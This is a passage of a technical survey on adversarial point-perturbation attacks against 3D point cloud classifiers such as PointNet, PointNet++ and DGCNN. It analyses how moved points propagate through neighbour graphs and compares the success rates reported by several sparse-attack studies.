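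Points that appear in very many lists are called hubs, a familiar problem in high-dimensional data. If a moved point became a hub in DGCNN's second graph, a single layer could spread its influence to the whole cloud. This example shows only that such a hub is possible. The features come from points on a two-dimensional surface, so they may occupy only a small part of the 64-dimensional space. Collins and colleagues extended Stone's argument to spaces described by distances alone, which suggests that the arrangement of the points matters more than the number of coordinates.

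### Short moves act through the neighbours

When a point moves a short way, most lists stay the same but the values on its links change. In the simplest version of EdgeConv, a link's value in channel m is ReLU(θ_m · (x_j − x_i) + φ_m · x_i). Suppose point p moves by a small vector δ and no list changes. Before the ReLU, the effects are:

- In the features of a neighbour that lists p, one link changes by θ_m · δ. The other links stay the same.
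- In p's own features, every link to another point changes by (φ_m − θ_m) · δ. Its link to itself changes by φ_m · δ.

Moving a point p changes a channel of a neighbour's feature only if p supplied that channel's maximum before the move or supplies it afterwards. The first layer has 64 channels and each list has 20 neighbours, so an average neighbour supplies about three of the maxima. Points at the edge of a patch supply more, because the formula takes its largest values there. A small move typically affects a few channels in each of about 20 neighbours, but it can affect every channel of p.

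This smooth behaviour ends when a neighbour list changes. Suppose p is the last of the 20 nearest neighbours of x_i, and another point on the opposite side of x_i is almost as close. Moving p slightly away from x_i then replaces it in the list with the other point. The vector x_j − x_i now points the other way, a jump of up to 0.56 on the sphere. If that edge determines a maximum, the feature can jump too.

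EdgeConv with a kNN graph is therefore not a continuous function of the coordinates, whereas plain PointNet is. As with FPS, these jumps do not show up in the gradients beforehand. Ball query has a similar discontinuity, because a point that crosses the boundary of a ball enters or leaves the neighbourhood all at once.

### Long moves act through the point's own features

If the moved point leaves the sphere's surface, a surface point lists it among its 20 nearest neighbours only if it is within about 0.28, the usual distance to the 20th neighbour. A point 0.2 above the surface still enters about 8 lists, but one more than about 0.28 away enters none. On a real object, the lists can reach farther where the surface is sparsely sampled.

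A long move off the surface therefore changes about 40 links, fewer than the 60 for a long move along it. But the moved point still has 20 neighbours, however far away they are. If it sits 0.5 below the surface, its links are between 0.50 and 0.54 long, about twice the longest ordinary link. They also point in broadly similar directions, so they no longer describe a patch of surface around the point.

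EdgeConv computes the moved point's features from these unusually long differences and from its unusual position. Such inputs are probably rare in clean training data, so the network's response to them is hard to predict. DGCNN's final pooling covers the features of every point. If it takes maxima, the moved point can change the summary of the whole cloud by having large enough feature values, even if it is not among any other point's nearest neighbours.

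The moved point's coordinate distance from the other points does not by itself determine whether it stays isolated in the later graphs. If its features are unlike those of all other points, it stays out of their neighbour lists in feature space too. If the first layer gives it ordinary features, it can become a neighbour of points all over the object.

### How far the effect spreads over four layers

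A point's features pass to the points that list it as a neighbour. If a moved point stays in about 20 neighbour lists, the first EdgeConv layer changes the features of about 20 other points. Each of those is also in about 20 lists, so the second layer can change about 400 points. Another factor of 20 exceeds the size of the cloud, so the third layer can change every point.

This pace holds only if the lists hardly overlap. In a graph fixed in 3D space they overlap heavily, because the neighbours of a point's neighbours lie mostly in the same area. On the sphere, each layer extends the affected patch by about 0.28, so the number of affected points is much smaller.

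| Stage | Points affected, graph fixed in 3D | Points affected, little overlap between lists |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | about 20 | about 20 |
| After layer 2 | about 80 | about 400 |
| After layer 3 | about 170 | all 1,024 |
| After layer 4 | about 290 | all 1,024 |

With a fixed graph, the effect would need about 12 layers to reach the far side of the sphere. DGCNN has only four layers, but its rebuilt graphs can link distant parts of the object, which Wang and colleagues describe as "nonlocal diffusion of information throughout the point cloud". The true spread probably lies between the two columns, unless a hub speeds it up. Moving a point along the surface can double the numbers for the early layers because it affects neighbours at both the old and new positions.

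Rebuilding the graph also lets changed features alter its links. If 21 points change enough after the first layer to get entirely new neighbours, and each affects 60 links, up to about 1,260 links differ in the second graph, or 6% of the total, compared with 0.3% in the first.

These numbers show how far a change can spread but not how large it is, because a point counts as affected even if its features change by a negligible amount. While the neighbour lists stay fixed, each layer can multiply the largest change by at most its Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 0.5 in every layer, the largest change shrinks to at most a sixteenth of its original size after four layers, but if it is 2, the change can grow up to sixteenfold. Taking the maximum can also block a change completely if other links supply all the largest values.

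An alignment network like PointNet's can bypass this gradual spread. It transforms the whole cloud, so one moved point can alter every input to the first EdgeConv layer. Wang and colleagues used an alignment network in their model for labelling the parts of an object but left it out of their ModelNet40 classifier.

### An isolated anchor in PointNet++

PointNet++ responds differently to a point far from the surface. In the version with one radius per level, a point moved to 0.5 below the sphere's surface is far enough away that FPS is certain to select it at both sampling levels.

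1. At the first level, the moved point becomes one of 512 anchors. Its ball has radius 0.2 and contains no other point. The only input, in the patch's local frame, is therefore (0, 0, 0). The resulting 128 features are the same for every isolated point, wherever it lies.
2. At the second level, it becomes one of 128 anchors. Its ball of radius 0.4 again contains only itself. The input is three zeros and the 128 fixed features, so the 256 output features are fixed too.
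3. At the last level, the network pools all 128 anchors in one group. The usual implementation measures their coordinates from the origin, so the moved point's actual position now enters the calculation for the first time.

An isolated anchor also has the lowest possible first-level features. Every ball contains its own anchor at local coordinates (0, 0, 0), so max pooling over any ball gives at least the isolated anchor's value in every channel. Isolation therefore cannot produce an unusually large feature at the first level, although the second level might still respond strongly to such low values.

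This trace suggests that an attacker who isolates a point in PointNet++ can influence the result mainly through the point's absolute position at the last level. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2021) reports distances consistent with this. In its one-point attack, the average Hausdorff distance was about 16 for PointNet++, far outside the unit sphere, compared with 1.7 for DGCNN and less than 0.9 for PointNet. But those averages don't show which part of the network caused the errors.

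A moved point is only partly isolated at intermediate distances. A point 0.3 above the surface has no other points in its first-level ball, but by the same sphere estimate it falls within the 0.4-radius balls of about two of the 128 second-level anchors and can influence them directly. The version of PointNet++ with several radii uses balls with radii of up to 0.4 at the first level and 0.8 at the second, so a point must be much farther away to be isolated and can enter more patches until then.

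With kNN grouping, the isolated point's position already affects the first level's features. If each patch takes the 16 nearest points, the neighbours of the anchor 0.5 below the surface are 0.50 to 0.53 away, about twice the normal maximum of 0.25. The first small PointNet then computes features from a patch unlike those on a clean surface. Networks that combine FPS with kNN grouping, such as PointMLP and the first Point Transformer, select the isolated point and group it with distant neighbours.

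Ren and colleagues also argue that ball query copes better with scattered outliers because an outlier is less likely to fall inside a surface point's ball than to be one of its nearest neighbours. On an evenly sampled sphere, however, a list of 20 neighbours extends to 0.28, only slightly beyond a ball of radius 0.2. Their explanation therefore applies only to outliers in that narrow gap or in sparse regions, where lists extend farther. For outliers farther away, the difference in the groups centred on them probably matters more.

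### Does combining neighbours dilute or spread the effect?

Researchers have proposed opposite answers. Tan and Kotthaus argue that the effect of a moved point is diluted. They generated one-point attacks against PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, then tested each set of altered clouds on the other two networks. PointNet++ and DGCNN were stable on the clouds made for PointNet. PointNet++ was also stable on the clouds made for DGCNN, but DGCNN was not stable on those made for PointNet++.

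They argue that combined neighbour features "disperse the attribution of a single point", meaning that the prediction depends less on any one point. They treat PointNet as an EdgeConv network with k = 1, in which no neighbours share a point's influence. They attribute the stability of PointNet++ to its patches of several sizes, which involve more points.

The transfer test is weak evidence for dilution, because an attack tuned to one network can fail on another if their weaknesses differ. When Tan and Kotthaus attacked the three networks directly, moving one point changed the predicted class of more than 90% of the clouds on each network.

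Zhao and colleagues found DGCNN more vulnerable than PointNet in most of their gradient-based attacks. They suggest that DGCNN's global kNN search "receives perturbations globally", while PointNet limits the noise by sampling local points. However, plain PointNet neither samples nor groups points, and DGCNN's first graph is local. More accurately, a moved point in plain PointNet affects only its own features before the final pooling, whereas in DGCNN it can affect the features of the whole cloud. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for example by keeping DGCNN's graph fixed.

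The effect of a moved point depends largely on how a layer combines neighbours. Suppose the move changes one link by an amount s in each of 20 points' neighbour lists. If the layer takes the mean of the 20 links in each list, each point changes by s/20, for a total change of s. If it takes the maximum, each point can change by the full s, for a total of up to 20s.

Copies do not necessarily do more harm. If the final pooling also takes maxima, 20 points with the same increase raise a channel no more than one point does. The copies then do additional harm only if they raise different channels or if later layers amplify them. If the final pooling takes a sum or mean, the copies add up.

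Dilution is therefore most plausible for short moves on a densely sampled surface, where other neighbours supply most of the maxima. Spreading is most plausible when the moved point stays in many neighbour lists and supplies their maxima, or when it becomes a hub in feature space. If no other point lists the moved point, neither effect applies, and the point acts through its own features, much as in PointNet, except that DGCNN also forces it to use distant neighbours. Tan and Kotthaus's attacks on DGCNN have an average Hausdorff distance of 1.7, so many of them probably produce points of this kind.

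In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) propose an explanation based on the attack instead. They allowed every point to move but limited how far, and DGCNN was generally the hardest of four networks to fool. They suggest that its neighbourhoods change during the attack, so the gradient can point in a very different direction from one step to the next. If so, the changing graph makes weak points harder to find but does not remove them. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When only one point could move and any wrong class counted as a success, their gradient-free search fooled DGCNN more often than their gradient attack did.

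Researchers could test whether an attack on DGCNN works through the moved point's own features or through the changes it causes in other points' features. After a successful attack, they could delete the moved point's features just before the final pooling and leave everything else unchanged. If the network then predicted the original class, the attack would have depended on the moved point's own features. If it still predicted the wrong class, the changes in other points would be enough to cause the error.

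## Experiments that move one to a few dozen points

Seven studies attacked trained networks by changing a small number of points. Two let a point move any distance. The other five penalised or capped the displacement, so the altered cloud stayed close to the original surface.

Most of the results are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one particular wrong class. The success rate of either kind is a lower bound on a network's sensitivity, because a better search might find edits that the attack missed.

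### The nudge study: one and ten points, any distance

Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40 and ModelNet10, a smaller set with ten classes. Their gradient attack first moves all the points, then starts over and moves only those that had shifted farthest. Their gradient-free search keeps a pool of candidate edits, scores each one by the network's output and recombines the best. It tried only about 1,000 altered clouds per object. The table gives the share of predictions that each attack changed.

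| Points moved | Attack | PointNet, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ModelNet10 | DGCNN, ModelNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gradient | 25.0% | 36.5% | 12.3% | 35.4% |
| 1 | gradient-free | 32.7% | 66.3% | 20.8% | 80.2% |
| 10 | gradient | 61.7% | 90.0% | 37.7% | 92.3% |
| 10 | gradient-free | 63.4% | 87.1% | 38.6% | 95.0% |

With one point, the gradient-free search did better on both networks, and its success rate on DGCNN was roughly twice that of the other attack. With ten points, the two attacks were about equally strong.

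Zhao and colleagues generally used 256 test clouds, but the gradient-free results in the table probably come from about 101, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/101 (66.3% is 67 out of 101). With a sample that small, the 66.3% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, still much less than the gap between the two networks.

In a control with random noise, moving one randomly chosen point by a distance similar to the gradient attack's changed 12.0% of PointNet's predictions on ModelNet40 and lowered its accuracy from about 89% to 82%. The one-point attack changed only about twice as many predictions. With ten points, the attack changed 61.7% of predictions and random noise changed 18.0%, even though the noise was larger (a total Euclidean length of 3.42, compared with 2.13 for the attack). Randomly moving 150 points changed 18.3% of predictions, barely more than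 moving ten.

In this control, each random edit was a single try, whereas the gradient-free search could pick the best of about 1,000. Zhao and colleagues also report no random control for DGCNN, so repeatedly moving a point at random might achieve some of its 66.3%.

In a transfer test, clouds with one point moved to fool PointNet changed 33.5% of DGCNN's predictions. The gradient attack on DGCNN itself changed 36.5%, so using DGCNN's own gradients added little. The same PointNet clouds changed only 19.9% of the predictions of a second PointNet trained from different initial weights.

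Moving one point was much less effective at making the network predict a chosen class. On ModelNet40, the targeted gradient attack succeeded on 11.5% of clouds for PointNet and 3.9% for DGCNN. The targeted gradient-free search succeeded on 19.8% for PointNet and 17.8% for DGCNN.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked networks that label every point in an indoor scene of 4,096 points. Moving one point lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 86.9% to 63.1% and PointNet's from 63.7% to 58.0%. A single edit therefore changed the labels of many points that had not moved. In DGCNN, the change could have spread through the neighbour graph or through a pooled summary of the whole cloud, which labelling networks often attach to every point. The experiment doesn't separate these two routes.

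### The one-point study: higher rates and longer moves

Tan and Kotthaus reached much higher rates with a single point. They chose it using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each point contributes to the predicted class by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real cloud. The attack moves the point that contributes most so as to lower the predicted class's score, adds random jolts when progress stalls, and stops as soon as the class changes.

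They drew 25 test clouds from each ModelNet40 class and kept the ones that the network classified correctly.

| Network | Success rate | Average Hausdorff distance | Altered clouds still within the original coordinate range | Altered clouds still misclassified after a new FPS start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.845 | 41.2% | no FPS |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 13.4% | no FPS |
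| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 8.8% | 17.8% |

The first three success rates match those in the 2021 preprint by Tan and Kotthaus. The 2023 conference version added PointMLP and the test of FPS starting points.

Two figures for PointNet differ between tables in the published version. One table gives a Hausdorff distance of 0.845 and a Chamfer distance of 0.000864, and another has the digits swapped, giving 0.864 and 0.000845. The text gives an average shift of 0.488 along each axis, which corresponds to a distance of 0.488 × √3 = 0.845, so the first pair is probably correct.

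The other discrepancy is in the results for a second attack, which starts with one point and adds more until the class changes. It succeeded on every PointNet cloud, but the average number of points it used is 2 in one table and 6 in another. On the other networks, it succeeded on at least 99.5% of clouds, using an average of 6 points for PointNet++, 3 for DGCNN and 13 for PointMLP.

The displacements in the one-point attack were very large. ModelNet40 coordinates run from −1 to 1, and most of the altered clouds had a point outside that range. Counting those clouds as failures lowers the success rates to about 41% for PointNet, 13% for PointNet++, 12% for DGCNN and 5% for PointMLP. These rates underestimate what one point can do within the range, because the attack was not designed to keep the point inside it.

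The results also depend on how the attack picks and moves its point. When Tan and Kotthaus chose the point by ordinary gradients instead, the success rate on PointNet fell to 82.5%. Without the random jolts, it was 56.1%. Replacing PointNet's max pooling also lowered the rate sharply.

The nudge study's 25.0% for the same network and budget therefore reflects its search method more than PointNet's robustness. The study even moved its point farther on average, 1.68 compared with 0.845. However, the two rates are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues did not restrict their test to correctly classified clouds.

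Targeted attacks were again harder. One-point attacks on PointNet succeeded for 58.5% of clouds when the target was the second most likely class, 20.9% when it was a randomly chosen class and 6.3% when it was the least likely class.

### What happens when FPS starts somewhere else

Tan and Kotthaus altered clouds to make PointNet++ and PointMLP misclassify them under one random seed, which fixes where FPS starts. They then classified the same clouds with other seeds, using five seeds in all. PointNet++ still misclassified only 9.4% of the clouds, and PointMLP 17.8%.

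Multiplying the two success rates gives the chance that a one-point attack works on a run with a new random start. That chance is about 9% for both networks (0.991 × 0.094 for PointNet++ and 0.529 × 0.178 for PointMLP), so the 99.1% success rate on PointNet++ is misleading if the attacker can't control the random start.

Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a new seed replaces the sampled points with adjacent or unrelated ones. That doesn't fully explain the case of a moved point 16 units away, since FPS selects such a point from any start. The other anchors do change, though. Because the attack stops at the first cloud that the network misclassifies, many of the altered clouds may be only just over the boundary between two classes, so slightly different anchors could restore the original prediction.

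An attack that continued until the error persisted across several random starts would test this explanation. It might succeed far more than 9% of the time, so the result is not enough to conclude that random starts protect a network.

### Kim and colleagues: penalties on number and distance

The attack by Kim and colleagues minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the number of moved points, the distance between the original and altered clouds, and a penalty that falls to zero once the network predicts the wrong class. It sets no fixed limit on how many points can move. Finding the smallest possible set of points is computationally intractable in general, so the attack gives each point a weight between 0 and 1 and penalises the sum of these weights instead of the number of moved points.

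| Network | ModelNet40: success rate | Average points moved | ScanObjectNN: success rate | Average points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 | 91.7% | 34 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 | 94.1% | 50 |
| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 | 66.5% | 103 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.9% | 57 | 86.3% | 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.2% | 45 | 55.9% | 47 |

SpiderCNN applies learned convolution filters to the points, and PointASNL adjusts its sampled points to cope with outliers and noise. On ModelNet40, the average Hausdorff distance ranged from 0.019 for PointNet to 0.042 for SpiderCNN. These distances are a small fraction of those in the one-point study, but the attack moved dozens of points and failed more often. DGCNN was among the hardest networks to fool with this attack, although in the nudge study it was easier to fool than PointNet.

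Kim and colleagues compared the points their attack chose on PointNet with the network's critical points. About half of the chosen points were critical, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbors of a critical point. This overlap alone is hard to interpret, because randomly chosen points would also overlap often if a large share of the cloud is critical.

In a second test, the attack on ScanObjectNN needed an average of 29 points when it began with the critical points, compared with 37 when it began with a random selection. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 88.0% instead of 90.2%. The critical points are therefore a useful place to start, but other points are vulnerable too.

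### Adding points close to the surface

In *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021) add points instead of moving existing ones. They strictly limit the number of added points, and each must stay within a fixed distance of an original point. In plain PointNet, added points can raise the pooled maxima but never lower them, so this attack has fewer options than one that moves points.

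| Limits on added points | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points, within 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| 100 points, within 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| 25 points, within 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| 100 points, within 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |

These are success rates on ModelNet40. The average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in these clouds is about 0.05, so the stricter limit keeps added points within roughly the usual point spacing of the surface. Even so, adding 25 points changed PointNet's predicted class for more than a third of the clouds. On ScanObjectNN, where only PointNet was tested, the four rates were 59.0%, 84.7%, 95.1% and 99.4%, which are higher than or about the same as those on ModelNet40.

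Under these limits, an attack's success depended heavily on how well it searched. With 25 moved points and a limit of 0.1, the new attack fooled PointNet on 88.5% of clouds, while two older attacks fooled it on 8.5% and 17.1%. The new attack takes large steps at first to explore the surface, then smaller ones. Tests using only the older attacks would have made PointNet look fairly robust to such edits.

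Arya and colleagues also noticed that the added points tend to spread out. When two of them are close together, one point's contribution to the result outweighs the other's. Max pooling would produce this effect because nearby points have similar features.

### Choosing points by shape

Two other attacks use the object's geometry to decide where to make changes. *Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) limits the changes to 5% of the points, or 102 of the 2,048 in each ModelNet40 cloud. The attack divides the space around the object into small blocks and favours solutions that leave most blocks untouched. It can move, add or delete points.

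Changing about 90 points stopped the network from classifying ModelNet40 objects accurately. On 3D MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted into clouds of about 20,000 points, changing about 100 points reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Adding random noise points did not reduce accuracy significantly.

The larger clouds have ten times as many points as the smaller ones, but the attack needed to change a similar number in both. If that number grew in proportion to cloud size, the larger clouds would have needed about 900 changed points. Max pooling could explain the similar counts, since the possible effect of one point on a maximum doesn't shrink as the cloud grows. The comparison is only suggestive, because the digit and furniture tasks are very different.

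Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *RDPA* (2025), scored each point by the shape of its local neighbourhood and selected the 36 highest-scoring points. This choice doesn't depend on the network under attack. They then trained a second network to move the selected points in a single pass, which takes about 0.03 seconds per cloud.

RDPA fooled PointNet on 93.5% of ModelNet40 clouds and 95.2% of ScanObjectNN clouds. The average Hausdorff distances were 0.095 and 0.072, compared with 0.020 on both datasets for the attack by Kim and colleagues, as measured in the same study. RDPA moves points farther partly because it was designed to be fast and to get past filters that remove outliers.

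Selecting the points by a saliency map, which ranks them by their influence on the network, gave 90.3% instead of 93.5%. PointNet was therefore vulnerable to at least two ways of choosing the 36 points, one based on the shape and the other on the network's response. This makes it less likely that protecting a few special points would solve the problem.

The RDPA experiments attacked only PointNet directly. The clouds made for it also fooled PointNet++ in 23.7% of cases, DGCNN in 15.6%, CurveNet (which groups points along curves) in 19.7% and PCT (a transformer) in 27.1%. An older attack that concentrates its changes in one region transferred to each of these networks in less than 3% of cases. The RDPA figures measure how well the edits transfer, so they do not show how sensitive each network would be to an attack designed for it.

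### SCP: choosing points that act together

*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rates with limited displacement. Its attack, SCP, succeeded on every test cloud from both datasets, on all four networks. The table gives the average number of points SCP moved, next to the results the paper lists for the attack by Kim and colleagues.

| Network | SCP, ModelNet40 | SCP, ScanObjectNN | Kim and colleagues' attack, ModelNet40 |
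|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 points | 32 points | 89.4% with 36 points |
| DGCNN | 62 points | 60 points | 73.6% with 138 points |
| Point Transformer, first version | 52 points | 53 points | 54.7% with 207 points |
| Mamba3D | 49 points | 51 points | 73.3% with 74 points |

The identity of the last network is slightly uncertain, because the reference given for Mamba3D is to a different model, PointMamba.

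The comparison of success rates favours SCP because Tang and colleagues tuned it to reach its maximum success rate before measuring the distortion, but ran the older sparse attacks with the settings from their original papers. Results for the older attack also vary between studies. Kim and colleagues reported 62.2% success with 107 points on DGCNN, rather than 73.6% with 138. Still, 100% success with about 50 points shows that the newer transformer and state space designs are vulnerable to small edits.

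SCP is based on the idea that the effect of moving two points may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because a network combines neighbouring points and passes the result through several nonlinear layers. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks ignored this and chose points as if each acted alone.

Their method first finds the 256 points with the largest gradients. It then builds a set one point at a time, adding a point only if the loss is still strictly convex in the positions of all the chosen points, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. Finally, it moves all the chosen points at the same time while penalising distortion.

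### Does SCP's test detect cooperation?

Take two points, A and B, each with a planned move. Let L(A) be the loss if only A makes its move, L(B) the loss if only B does, and L(mix) the loss if both go half of the way. For equal weights, the condition that Tang and colleagues print for cooperation is

L(mix) > ½ L(A) + ½ L(B)

They state that strict convexity guarantees this inequality, but it guarantees the reverse, L(mix) < ½ L(A) + ½ L(B). Between any two points on its graph, a strictly convex function lies below the straight line joining them.

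Tang and colleagues minimise their loss and give negative cross-entropy as an example, so a lower value means a stronger attack and an attacker wants the reversed inequality. The printed inequality would be right for ordinary cross-entropy, which an attacker tries to increase. The error therefore looks like a mix-up between the two conventions, and correcting it doesn't change the method.

A more serious problem is that the condition can hold when the points do not interact at all. Suppose the loss is

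L(x, y) = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

where x and y are how far A and B have moved. This function is strictly convex. It starts at 2, and moving either point by 1 lowers it to 1. Moving both lowers it to 0, exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Yet L(mix) is 0.5, which is less than the average of 1, so the corrected condition counts the two points as cooperative. Detecting a real interaction would require comparing the effect of both full moves with the sum of the separate effects.

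In plain PointNet, ReLU and max-pooling make the class scores piecewise linear in the coordinates. Within each piece, negative cross-entropy therefore curves downward or stays flat, so under that loss SCP could accept points only because it allows very slight downward curvature. The full PointNet might also have some upward curvature, because its alignment networks multiply the coordinates by a matrix that depends on those coordinates.

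The experiments don't settle whether the convexity test is useful. Tang and colleagues compared their step-by-step selection with a slower version that computes all the curvatures at once. On PointNet, both reached 100% success with 34 points, but the step-by-step version took about 12 seconds and the slower one about 88. The shortcut therefore saved time without lowering the success rate or requiring more points, but both versions use the convexity test. Tang and colleagues didn't compare them with an attack that picks the 34 points with the largest gradients and moves them with the same optimiser.

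The measured success rates hold whether or not the theory is correct. When Tang and colleagues limited SCP to two points, it still fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 clouds and 89.3% of ScanObjectNN clouds. With five points, the rates were 98.0% and 96.8%.

### Fewer points need longer moves

The same experiment gives the clearest measurements of how the number of points trades off against displacement. The last column shows a typical displacement per point (the root mean square), calculated by dividing the Euclidean norm of all the moves combined by the square root of the number of points.

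| Points moved by SCP on PointNet, ModelNet40 | Success rate | Reported Hausdorff distance | Total Euclidean length | Typical displacement per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.061 | 0.449 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.019 | 0.443 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.009 | 0.476 | 0.11 |
| about 34 | 100% | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.09 |

The reported Hausdorff distances are much smaller than the typical displacements. They are probably squared, because their square roots (0.25 for 0.061 and about 0.06 for 0.003) are much closer to the values in the last column. If so, the two-point attack moves each point by roughly a third of the sphere's radius, which is not subtle. Tang and colleagues also list Hausdorff distances for the attack by Kim and colleagues, whose published formula does not square them, so the two sets may not be comparable.

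The total length hardly changes between 2 and 20 points, so the displacement per point falls roughly with the square root of the number of points. With four times as many points, each one moves about half as far.

The results for added points fit the same rule. Arya and colleagues tested limits of 100 points within 0.05 and 25 points within 0.1, which both allow a total Euclidean length of 0.5. The success rates were almost equal for DGCNN (29.3% and 28.7%) and close for PointNet++ (52.5% and 56.5%). On PointNet, the attack with fewer points and longer distances succeeded more often (88.5% compared with 77.6%).

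If all the points had equal and independent effects, moving 34 points instead of 2 would let each one move one-seventeenth as far. In SCP, the typical displacement fell only by a factor of about 3.6. One likely reason is that the first points chosen are the most influential. Max pooling may also discard the effects of some of the added moves, and the averages may include harder clouds because the success rate rises from 87.8% to 100%. Any cooperation between the points was too weak to outweigh these effects.

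Moving more points does not always make an attack more successful. In RDPA, the success rate peaked at 36 points, then declined, and improved only slightly beyond 128, although the Hausdorff distance fell as the number of points grew. RDPA moves points with a trained network instead of optimising each cloud separately, so the peak may reflect the limits of that network.

Tang and colleagues varied the number of points only on PointNet, which does not sample or group points. The closest evidence on this trade-off for PointNet++ and DGCNN comes from Arya and colleagues, who added points instead of moving them.

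## Why experiments disagree about which network is most fragile

The nudge study found DGCNN easier to fool than PointNet. Five other studies attacked both networks and found DGCNN harder to fool, although the difference was small in one of them.

| Study | How far points may move | Search method | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | no limit | gradient, and gradient-free | PointNet |
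| Tan and Kotthaus | no limit | gradient with random jolts | DGCNN, slightly |
| Kim and colleagues | penalty on distance | gradient | DGCNN |
| Arya and colleagues | added points stay within 0.05 or 0.1 of the cloud | gradient with shrinking steps | DGCNN |
| Tang and colleagues | penalty on distance | gradient and curvature | DGCNN |
| Hamdi and colleagues | every point may move, up to a cap per coordinate | gradient | DGCNN |

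The gradient-free search cannot fully explain the odd result in the first row. With one point on ModelNet40, the gradient attack in the same study also fooled DGCNN more often than PointNet, though by a smaller margin.

### Short moves and long moves

A point that moves a short distance keeps its old neighbours, whose features can hide the change. A long move off the surface isolates the point, which then affects the network mainly through its own features. DGCNN's neighbourhoods should therefore help it most against short moves. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* similarly distinguishes moves off the surface, which add noise, from moves along it, which change how the points are distributed.

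The table partly supports this idea. All four studies that capped or penalised displacement found DGCNN harder to fool. Neither the nudge study nor Tan and Kotthaus set a limit, yet Tan and Kotthaus's attack still succeeded less often on DGCNN than on PointNet, even though it moved the point twice as far on DGCNN. Removing the limit may eliminate most of DGCNN's advantage, but that doesn't explain why the order reversed in the nudge study.

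Hamdi and colleagues' results also suggest that the advantage depends on tight limits. They tested 250 clouds from ten ModelNet40 classes. With a cap of 0.18 on the change to each coordinate, their AdvPC attack fooled DGCNN on 94.8% of the clouds and PointNet on 98.8%, a difference of ten clouds. An older attack fooled both networks on every cloud under the same cap.

### Total movement and longest movement

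The ranking can also depend on how a study measures the size of an edit. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten attacks that can move many or all of the points. On ModelNet40, each attack fooled PointNet and DGCNN on more than 95% of clouds, so the size of the edits is more useful than the success rates for comparing the two networks.

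All ten attacks needed more total movement on DGCNN than on PointNet, measured as the Euclidean length of all the moves combined. But seven of them produced a smaller Hausdorff distance on DGCNN, which reflects the longest movement. For SubAttack, one of the paper's two new attacks, the total length was 0.296 on DGCNN and 0.163 on PointNet, while the Hausdorff distances were 0.0051 and 0.0072. The seven attacks probably spread small shifts over many points on DGCNN and concentrated the movement in fewer points on PointNet. For these attacks, PointNet is therefore more fragile when measured by total movement, but DGCNN is more fragile when measured by longest movement.

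The ranking also depends on the dataset. On the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, three of the ten attacks, including both new ones, needed less total movement on DGCNN than on PointNet. SubAttack, for example, needed 0.137 on DGCNN and 0.215 on PointNet.

Tang and colleagues' SCP attack shows a similar shift. On ModelNet40's clean CAD models, its moves totaled 1.38 in length on DGCNN and 0.52 on PointNet. On ScanObjectNN's real scans, the totals were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.67, although SCP still moved nearly twice as many points on DGCNN. DGCNN's advantage may therefore be smaller on real scans. Kim and colleagues' attack is an exception, because it succeeded much less often on DGCNN on both datasets.

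### When gradients mislead the attacker

Hamdi and colleagues suggest that DGCNN's changing neighbour lists mislead gradient attacks. If so, part of DGCNN's apparent robustness comes from the attacks failing to find point clouds that fool it, and a better search could still find them.

Gradient masking is when a network looks robust because attacks that follow its gradients miss changes that would fool it. Typical signs are that a search without gradients beats one that uses them, or that clouds made to fool a different network work about as well as clouds made with the network's own gradients. DGCNN showed both signs in the nudge study.

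The gradient-free search and the gradient attack differed most on ModelNet10. With one point, the gradient-free search fooled DGCNN more than twice as often as the gradient attack, but with ten points the two were almost equal. This may be because gradients miss the jumps that occur when a point enters or leaves a neighbour list, but an attacker with ten points has enough other ways to succeed.

Two details of the gradient attack offer a simpler explanation:

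- **Choice of point.** The attack commits to its point before it makes the final moves. The gradient-free search follows an earlier one-pixel attack on images, so it can presumably vary the point as well as the position. One bad choice ruins a one-point attack but matters much less when there are nine other points.
- **Step size.** With one point, the attack moved in steps of 0.5 along each axis, a quarter of the width of the whole cloud. It could easily jump over a small region where the prediction changes. With ten points, the steps were only 0.1.

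Gradient searches also get stuck on PointNet, which has no neighbour graph. Tan and Kotthaus's attack did well there only with its random jolts. When Arya and colleagues added 100 points within 0.05 of the cloud, their success rate on PointNet was 67.0% with constant steps and 77.6% with steps that started large and shrank.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the graph by attacking two versions of the same trained DGCNN, one that recomputes its graph as usual and one that keeps the neighbour lists of the unaltered cloud. If changes in the graph make the gradients misleading, the gap between the two kinds of search should be much smaller on the version with fixed lists.

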